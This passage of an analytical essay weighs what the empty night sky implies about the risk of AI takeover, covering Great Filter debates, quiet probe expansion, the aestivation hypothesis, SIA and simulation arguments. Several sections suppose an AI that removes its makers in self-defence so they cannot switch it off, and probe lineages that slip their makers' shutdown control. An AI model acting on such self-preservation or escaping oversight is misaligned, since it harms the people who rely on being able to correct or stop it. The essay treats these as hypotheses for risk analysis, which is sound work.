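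Selection of this kind begins only after the machines start to copy themselves and spread, so it doesn't explain why an AI would send out its first probe. Walton noted that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to avoid expansion altogether. An AI that wanted the future to match its present goals might decide not to expand because it feared its distant descendants more than it valued the resources they could collect.

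Walton's second argument is that it is contrived to suppose an AI would be aggressive enough to eradicate its makers but have no interest in expanding. He thought it more reasonable that such events also destroy the machines, or that we are the first species in the galaxy to get this far. He preferred the latter explanation, which he called the Rare AI scenario.

It seems less strange for a single AI to take over its planet and then not expand. An AI with a limited goal might remove its makers in self-defence, because they could switch it off, and have no reason to expand to distant stars that pose no such threat. Walton's objection is much stronger if the same thing has to happen on many planets, with no known exception.

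Some of Walton's readers suggested a cause that would keep every civilization from expanding. One argued that space might be too hostile for anyone to colonize, perhaps even AIs, because it is so unlike the environment they would leave and the smallest mistake could be disastrous. Walton answered that our own machines have already left the Solar System, and that an AI able to wipe out humanity should find space travel easier than we do. But Voyager and its successors don't build copies of themselves, so they don't prove that machines could live off local materials indefinitely. If self-replication in space were physically impossible, that would stop every civilization's machines from spreading this way, but nobody in the discussion identified a reason why it would be.

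### Expanding without being noticed

Ivliev accepts that some civilizations would expand but doubts that their expansion would be easy to see. He considers the decisive step to be "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", when AI-run industry can maintain and extend itself beyond the home planet with little biological help. This requires robots that can build and repair, factories that use local materials, computers that last for centuries, and probes that can reach nearby stars. His rough guess is that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this step.

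He sorts expansions along two axes, one running from biological settlers to machines and the other from quiet to loud, where loud expansions use energy on the scale of whole stars or galaxies. He expects successful expansions to be quiet and carried out by machines. He thinks their purpose would be to insure against disaster, make scientific observations, and preserve knowledge and life. Small probes that stay dormant most of the time could do this. They would select their targets, limit how often they copied themselves, and leave living worlds alone, so they would produce little waste heat.

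This differs from a proposal by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argued that rational AI would discourage galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that what is rational depends on the goal, and that if an AI gives any weight to its long-term survival, sending a few backups to other stars is worth the tiny amount of resources it would take. He also objects that Popov's idea requires uniformity among civilizations, because even if most chose not to expand, a few with different values could seed a large region.

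The same reasoning weakens the claim that expansion would be quiet. An AI with an open-ended goal would have little reason to leave most of the starlight unused, and the goals Ivliev describes seem to suit a careful civilization better than an AI that has just destroyed one. The probes would also have to stay quiet through many generations. In his example, a civilization launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for every star within 100 light-years. If each probe leads to two or three more, there are between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Going from 10,000 probes to a billion takes 10 to 17 rounds of copying. Ivliev assumes that the makers could still shut down any probe, but an order would take 10,000 years to reach one 10,000 light-years away. If one line of probes stopped following its original limits, it could fill the galaxy with much more visible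 machines.

The grabby aliens model assumes that expansion is visible, so its conclusions from the empty sky would not apply to quiet machines. Ivliev thinks the model would still limit how common expanding civilizations are, but this would be true only if quiet machines prevented new civilizations from arising. If they spared living worlds, as he expects, civilizations like ours could keep appearing among them, and neither our existence nor how early we appeared would be evidence against quiet machines.

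Ivliev's main conclusion is that probably no old civilization within reach of us crossed the threshold. If one had, he thinks at least a few probes or other traces should be in or near the Solar System, and nobody has found any. This evidence is limited because, as he acknowledges, searches for such objects remain underdeveloped. A small dormant probe on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice.

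### Hiding from older rivals

One participant in the *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* thread suggested that several AIs might be colonizing the galaxy in secret, each afraid that an older one would notice and destroy it. Another replied that expanding conflicts with hiding, because collecting the energy of many stars produces heat that is hard to conceal.

A third participant described the choice as a game. A hundred players sit in separate rooms, and one is the "big player", though nobody knows which. Everyone chooses to expand or hide. If the big player expands, it wins a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If the big player hides, everyone who hides gets a small prize, and everyone who expands gets nothing.

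The thread left the numbers open, but they are easy to work out. Let the large prize be B, the small prize S, and the chance that any other player hides r. By expanding, you win B only if you are the big player, so you can expect B/100. By hiding, you win S if the big player hides, whether that is you or someone else, so you can expect S(1 + 99r)/100. Hiding is therefore the better choice when

S(1 + 99r) > B

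If the large prize is ten times the small one, hiding is the better choice as long as each of the others has more than about a 9 percent chance of hiding. If the large prize is fifty times the small one, that threshold rises to about 49 percent. If it is more than a hundred times the small one, expanding is better whatever the others do.

If the large prize is less than a hundred times the small one, the game has two stable outcomes, everyone hiding or everyone expanding, in which no player gains by switching alone. A critic in the thread argued that the real prize for expansion must be larger than all the hiding prizes combined, because stars burn away unused while everyone hides. With a hundred players, this makes expansion the better choice for anyone who values resources in proportion to their amount. The game's author replied that civilizations might be averse to risk. Few people would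 accept an even chance of colonizing Mars or wiping out humanity, and an equally cautious civilization might hide even when the expected prize for expanding was larger.

Hiding comes closer than modest goals to explaining why every civilization would behave the same way, because the threat gives them all the same reason to keep quiet. But a civilization that believed it was the oldest, or cared little about survival, would still expand. Someone would then have to stop it, which is hard if it expands fast. A hidden rival 10,000 light-years from the start of an expansion at 0.99c would first see it when the front was only 100 light-years away. By then the machines would have reached everything within 9,900 light-years of their start, and light from their activity would be on its way to everyone else.

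A rival could stop an expansion at its source only if it already had weapons or monitors there. One participant imagined an ancient civilization with outposts buried in the crust of every planet, ready to remove any newcomer that threatened to consume the galaxy. This would explain why we see no signs of other civilizations even if newcomers varied widely, but it requires the first civilization to have already expanded everywhere and left almost no visible trace.

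### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilizations have expanded and are now mostly inactive. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It rests on Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is a physical constant. Computers can avoid much of this cost by running steps that are reversible, but correcting errors requires some erasure. The lower the temperature, the more erasures each joule buys.

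The cosmic microwave background is now at about 2.7 kelvin. As the universe expands, it will cool to a floor of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, roughly 1.4 trillion years from now. A civilization that saved its energy until then could in principle do 10^30 times as much computation with it. By this reckoning, the mass-energy of Earth alone would eventually support more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would today. A civilization with limited aims could therefore wait at home, although Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that this would not stop less patient ones from expanding.

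They also asked why the owners of stars would leave them shining if they were saving energy. A typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, so owners who could later convert the remaining mass into energy would lose little by letting it burn. The owners might still want to prevent other losses, such as gas escaping into intergalactic space, and astronomers could look for signs of this. Moving galaxies together before cosmic expansion separates them would be very visible, and nobody has seen it.

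Sandberg and colleagues recognized that their explanation seemed to require every civilization to make the same choice, and wrote that one unusual civilization, or even a group within it, would be enough to undermine the explanation. They proposed that a sleeping civilization would want to protect its resources, so it might leave machines to stop younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes. If we lived inside such a territory, its owners' rules would look to us like a universal pattern. This would account for the uniformity, but it also assumes that the owners have solved their own coordination problems, that they can hold their territory, and that their machines remain effective and invisible for billions of years.

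Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, attacked the reason for waiting. The gain from cold surroundings applies if a computer must release its heat into the microwave background. But today's universe contains many things that are far from equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones, and these can absorb the disorder instead. If a system has entropy S and could hold at most S_max, both measured in natural units, it can support at most

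(S_max − S)/ln 2

erasures, whatever the temperature of the background. A civilization can therefore use these reserves now without reducing what it can do later, as long as it keeps the waste under its own control.

According to their analysis, waiting becomes worthwhile only after the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within it. The cooling of the background radiation also gives it a reason to expand. It could trap some of today's radiation in an insulated container and later use the temperature difference between the container and the colder sky. More matter would allow more containers, so even cold, inert matter would be worth taking.

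Bennett and colleagues used a simplified model that leaves out some effects of cosmic expansion, and they weren't sure that waiting would still have any benefit in a more realistic model. Their reply doesn't establish that an active civilization would be easy to see, because a civilization that limited its waste would radiate little heat. But it would have reason to stop starlight from escaping into space, which could make its galaxies unusually dark.

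### One expansion that prevents all the others

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that the first life able to travel between stars destroys all its competition, probably without meaning to, much as builders flatten an anthill. A single rogue AI could fill a supercluster with copies of itself. Morality and politics would not prevent this, he argued, because one exception is enough and nobody could stop every one. We haven't met such an expansion because we could exist only before one arrived. He concluded that we are the first, and that we will probably destroy the others.

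This proposal does not require every civilization to restrain itself. It relies on one civilization expanding visibly, which would be a problem for the other explanations. It also works well within a single galaxy. Berezin noted that an expansion could cross the Milky Way in as little as 100,000 years, while intelligent life took 3.5 billion years to evolve on Earth. If civilizations arise millions of years apart in each galaxy, the first would usually fill its galaxy before a second appeared. Any civilization that reached our stage would then find its galaxy empty, as we do.

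Other galaxies would have first civilizations of their own, which is a problem for Berezin's proposal. Berezin gave 500 million years as the minimum time to fill a supercluster, and many galaxies had billions of years to produce a civilization before ours appeared. If their first civilizations usually expanded visibly, we should by now see some of those expansions or have been reached by them. Near-light speed could hide the ones still on their way, but only if we accept the disputed step of taking our own survival for granted. Otherwise, the proposal requires first civilizations to be rare across our whole past light cone.

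## What does an empty sky imply about the risk from AI on Earth?

People who cite the empty sky in arguments about AI often conflate three claims: that an AI which takes over its planet and expands can't be the Great Filter, that such takeovers are rare in the universe, and that one is therefore unlikely on Earth. The first follows from the filter's definition, whatever astronomers find. The other two depend on how many civilizations have had the chance to build such an AI.

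### What the empty sky limits

Let N be the number of civilizations we should expect to have reached our stage in our past light cone, ignoring the fact that earlier expansions might have prevented some of them. Let a be the chance that such a civilization produces an AI that takes over and then expands visibly. The expected number of these expansions is N × a, which takes the place of N in Olson's formulas. If they start independently, the chance that none has started is

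exp(−N × a)

This falls below 5 percent when N × a is more than about 3. If no machines are here and none are in view, N × a is probably below 3, but this doesn't limit N or a separately. If N is 1,000, a is probably below 0.3 percent, but if N is 0.01, a could be 100 percent, because there was probably nobody else to lose control of an AI.

The limit is looser for critics who take our existence as given. They count only expansions that would be in view but not yet here, so for them the condition is

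N × a × (1 − v³) < 3

This allows N × a to be as high as 11 at 0.9c, about 100 at 0.99c and about 1,000 at 0.999c. The table gives the highest value of a under each limit.

| Civilizations expected at our stage (N) | Our existence counts as evidence | Existence taken as given, 0.9c | Existence taken as given, 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 30% | no limit | no limit |
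| 100 | 3% | 11% | no limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 11 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures assume that astronomers would have recognized every expansion in view. By a rough estimate, G-HAT's infrared survey would have detected only 0.4 percent of them at 0.1c and 8 percent at 0.99c. If we use only that survey and take our existence as given, N × a could be as high as 750 at 0.1c or 1,300 at 0.99c. Counting our existence as evidence lowers the limit back to about 3 at 0.99c, but only to 600 at 0.1c, because slow machines would rarely have reached us yet.

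Even 1,300 expansions would be very few among the roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe. So if expanding AIs are as visible as these estimates assume, they are rare per star. But we could learn about our own prospects only from how rare they are per civilization, which depends on N.

Even a low value of a would not show that the risk on Earth is low. The value leaves out any AI that takes over its own world but does not spread to others. It is also an average, so a careless civilization could face a much higher risk than most. We can apply the average to ourselves only if we have no reason to think we are unusual.

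### Why a late filter and a high risk from AI pull apart

Many civilizations may have reached our stage, or most of those that did may have produced an expanding AI, but the empty sky suggests that probably not both are true. This is why Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, treated belief in a late filter as conflicting with belief in a high risk from AI.

A small example shows how much each belief should change. Suppose that N is either 0.01 or 1,000, that a is either 50 percent or 0.1 percent, and that all four combinations start with a credence of 25 percent. If we count our existence as evidence, a perfect search that finds nothing changes the credences to these:

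| | a = 50% | a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| N = 0.01 | 42% | 42% |
| N = 1,000 | practically zero | 16% |

The empty sky has mainly lowered the estimate of N. Credence in the crowded universe has dropped from 50 percent to 16, but credence in the high risk has dropped only from 50 to 42. Someone who was already sure that N was 1,000 would have to almost rule out the high risk, while someone who was sure that N was 0.01 would learn very little about the risk from AI.

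Lewis recognized this possibility. He wrote that a planet might have a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, and that such life might have a 1 in 10 chance of getting through an intelligence explosion safely. With 10^22 stars and one planet around each, N would be 10^−78, so we would see an empty sky even if AI destroyed nine civilizations in ten. He still thought the empty sky was substantial evidence for attributing a smaller proportion of the total risk to AI. That is a weaker claim than that the risk from AI is low, because the proportion can also fall if we become more worried about something else.

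Some of the people most afraid of AI agreed with him about the filter. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* said that people around the Singularity Institute, which worked on the danger from AI, had always thought unfriendly AI made the empty sky harder to explain. Another suspected and hoped that some hidden factor makes civilizations rare, and warned against assuming that anyone who fears AI must endorse every argument that makes it look more threatening.

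A civilization that kept control of its AI might also expand, and its machines might look much the same from a distance. If b is the chance of such an expansion, the empty sky limits N × (a + b). It is therefore no more evidence against losing control of AI than against keeping control and expanding.

Armstrong used this wider category in a very short LessWrong post of August 2014, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. He argued that a civilization with AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must act before a civilization builds AI. If AI is easy to build, we could have built it already or be about to, so the filter must lie behind us.

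"Hard" has to mean that almost no civilization ever builds AI. One reader pointed out that if AI only takes another fifty years, the filter could still lie within those years, in which case we are about to die out. Another reader thought this unlikely, because civilizations would develop technologies in different orders, and the same lethal invention would have to come just before AI nearly every time. One suggestion for such an invention was AI-powered weapons. The closer a civilization is to building AI, the less time is left for a filter to destroy it first.

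Other readers questioned whether AI would find colonization easy. One thought the conclusion too strong because, if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must be true, and it might be that we have misunderstood astrophysics. Another doubted that anything self-replicating could survive a journey between stars. If nothing could, a and b would both be close to zero no matter how easy AI was to build, but AI could still take over its home planet.

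### How many civilizations should we have expected?

The answer now depends on N, and evidence about N from outside astronomy has to come mostly from chemistry and biology. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord examined how little we know and argued that the paradox comes from treating very uncertain numbers as known, as people usually do when they multiply single best guesses together in the Drake equation.

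"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example with nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the middle values gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilization, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10^−44. But drawing the nine values at random from their ranges produces an empty galaxy 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

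Nobody knows how often life starts from non-living chemicals, so Sandberg and his co-authors gave the rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They centred it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a high rate that makes an empty universe less likely. The mean number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Their model gave a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

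They then updated these figures on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found in a sample of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in G-HAT's survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

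The G-HAT row is based on a 50 percent chance that galaxy-wide civilizations are possible and, if they are, on one civilization in a hundred becoming galaxy-wide. In the row on settlers, their absence here counts as evidence, though critics of the observability argument refuse to count it.

A systematic mistake, such as looking for the wrong signs, could also make all of these figures wrong. If there were a 10 percent chance that we would have missed other civilizations whatever they did, Bayes' rule would reduce the 85 percent figure to about 76 percent. A 50 percent chance would reduce it to about 53 percent.

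Only the row with no evidence can supply a value for N in the model, because the others already account for the empty sky or the absence of settlers here, so using them would count that evidence twice. That row covers civilizations that are detectable at the same time, while N includes every civilization that has ever reached our stage. Adjusting for this difference lowers the chance that N is below one to about one in three.

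Even if every civilization at our stage produced an expanding AI, we would still have about a one in three chance of seeing an empty sky, which weakens any inference from the sky to the risk on Earth. An empty sky therefore favours the theory that civilizations never produce such an AI over the theory that they always do by at most about 3 to 1.

The empty sky barely changes the odds in less extreme comparisons. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether a is 50 percent or 0.1 percent. In a rough calculation using the distribution from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the empty sky shifts those odds to about 49 to 51. In most of the crowded universes that the distribution allows, N is so large that even 0.1 percent would have produced a great many expansions, so the empty sky rules out those universes under either value of a.

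Sandberg and his co-authors reached the same conclusion about extinction in general, writing that the empty sky is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon die out. Updating on the empty sky reduced their median estimate of how likely life is to begin by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but reduced the median lifetime of a civilization by no more than half. The empty sky would be stronger evidence if we could narrow the uncertainty about the steps that led to us to less than about seven orders of magnitude, for example by learning how easily life begins.

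### Grace's case for a late filter

Our own existence may also be evidence about N. In March 2010, Grace's *SIA doomsday* applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the filter by comparing possible worlds that differ in where the filter lies.

For example, suppose there are three possible worlds, each with a million planets and an average of one expansion. In the first, one planet reaches our stage and is certain to expand. In the second, a thousand reach our stage and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of expanding. In the third, all million reach it and each has a 1 in a million chance. An empty sky is about as likely in the second as in the third, so seeing one doesn't help us distinguish between them. But under SIA, we weight each world by its number of civilizations like ours, so the third is a thousand times as likely as the second and a million times as likely as the first.

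The shift can outweigh almost any starting opinion. Grace considered someone who sees a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects the part ahead to reduce the number of civilizations by at most a factor of ten. If the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, then having 11 of them ahead instead of at most one means that at least 10^10 times as many civilizations reach our stage. That raises the odds that half lies ahead from one in a billion to ten to one in favour.

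Grace tested three rules in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). SIA and one other rule reliably pointed to a greater danger of extinction, while the results of the Self-Sampling Assumption varied with the model's parameters.

Two early objections have not held up well. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* began as an attack on Grace's argument, but its author later added a note saying that the argument works and that the attack had framed the problem badly. *SIA won't doom you* objects that all arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. An empty sky in a very young galaxy would be no sign of a filter, since nobody would have had time to spread. This is a good reason to put dates into the model, but when Olson and Ord later did so, SIA still lowered their estimate of the chance that a civilization like ours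 expands.

For anyone who accepts SIA, then, N is probably large and both a and b are tiny. The tiny a seems like good news about AI, but the tiny b means that something stops nearly every civilization at our stage from expanding at all. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that a late filter other than unfriendly AI suggests an unidentified risk much more likely than an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. That risk would have to leave nothing behind that spreads. Another commenter replied that the late filter was itself a big assumption, "both uncertain and decisive if made".

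The obstacle need not be deadly, but it might be an AI that takes over and never leaves its planet. Under SIA, an expanding AI would be unlikely to end us, but AI in general would be no safer.

### What simulated observers would change

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI and the long-term future, doubts that SIA leads to a late filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post by Mark Xu based on interviews with Shulman, sets out his reasoning. Neither Shulman nor Xu endorses SIA, and the post covers only what follows from accepting it.

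Xu divides the filter into the chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage and the chance that such a civilization then expands. Suppose the product of the two must be about 10^−10, and every order of magnitude for the first chance is equally plausible beforehand. SIA then gives a 90 percent chance that more than one star in ten has produced a civilization like ours and fewer than one in a billion of those civilizations expands. Xu notes that this is too simple, because if civilizations were that common, we would have found some nearby.

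His main objection is that Grace counts only observers on young planets. A civilization that spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier history, and even a small share of its resources would be enough to simulate far more people in our apparent situation than ever lived on unexpanded planets. If it produced a trillion times as many per galaxy, SIA would favour that scenario over Grace's by a trillion to one. Anyone who uses SIA to overrule ordinary evidence about the filter has little reason to ignore this result.

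The number of simulated observers is greatest when expansions are common enough to use most of the available resources. This takes roughly one expansion in each region a civilization could reach, and more would add few observers. SIA therefore no longer favours a universe where nearly every civilization fails. It implies that we are probably simulated and provides little evidence about late filters outside the simulation.

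The simulation argument removes the case for a late filter, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. The simulators could be descendants of people who kept control of their AI, or machines that replaced their makers and run simulations to study how other civilizations develop. The argument also works only for someone prepared to believe that we are simulated. If we assume that we are not, we no longer count the simulated observers, and Grace's case for a late filter holds again.

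### The empty sky as reassurance

Some people still find the empty sky reassuring. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a LessWrong post, combines two rules of thumb. The first is that established trends usually continue. If AI's growth continues for long enough, a planet or star will start to behave in ways that nature can't explain. The second is the Copernican principle, that we are probably not special. If AI could take over here, it has probably done so in countless other places, yet we see no trace of it. The author concludes that growth must stop before it becomes visible from far away.

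The reply about near-light expansion doesn't help much against this version. The post points out that our local group of galaxies has over a trillion stars, many of them as old as the Sun, so machines from almost any earlier expansion there would already have reached us. That is right if we count our existence as evidence. But it only limits the number of expansions. To conclude that the risk per civilization is low, the post also has to assume that civilizations are common.

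The Copernican principle can't support that assumption, because every civilization lives on a planet that produced one, even if only one planet in the universe ever did. To infer a large N from our own existence, the author would need something like SIA, which leads to Grace's late filter or Xu's simulations.

One reader objected that the post treats the silence as evidence against destructive AIs but not against civilizations in general. The reader argued that similar reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. Among so many stars, some civilizations must have wanted to expand, and none has reached us, so something probably destroys them, and AI is a strong candidate. The reader considered both arguments equally unsound. The post's argument leaves out that civilizations that survived AI are missing too, and the opposite argument leaves out that a victorious AI would also expand. The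 reader thought we should conclude instead that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed.

The post is less reassuring than its title. Its author accepts that self-annihilation could be the limit on growth, and ends by saying that there are good reasons to worry about the Great Filter. The author considers it unlikely, however, that an AI would destroy humanity and then happen to stop before anyone could see it from a distance.

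But a limit on growth could stop an AI after it had taken over the Earth, when it tried to spread to other stars. The author places the limit somewhere below 100,000 to 10 million times humanity's present energy use, and estimates that using all the energy available to a planet would take only about 1,000 times present use.
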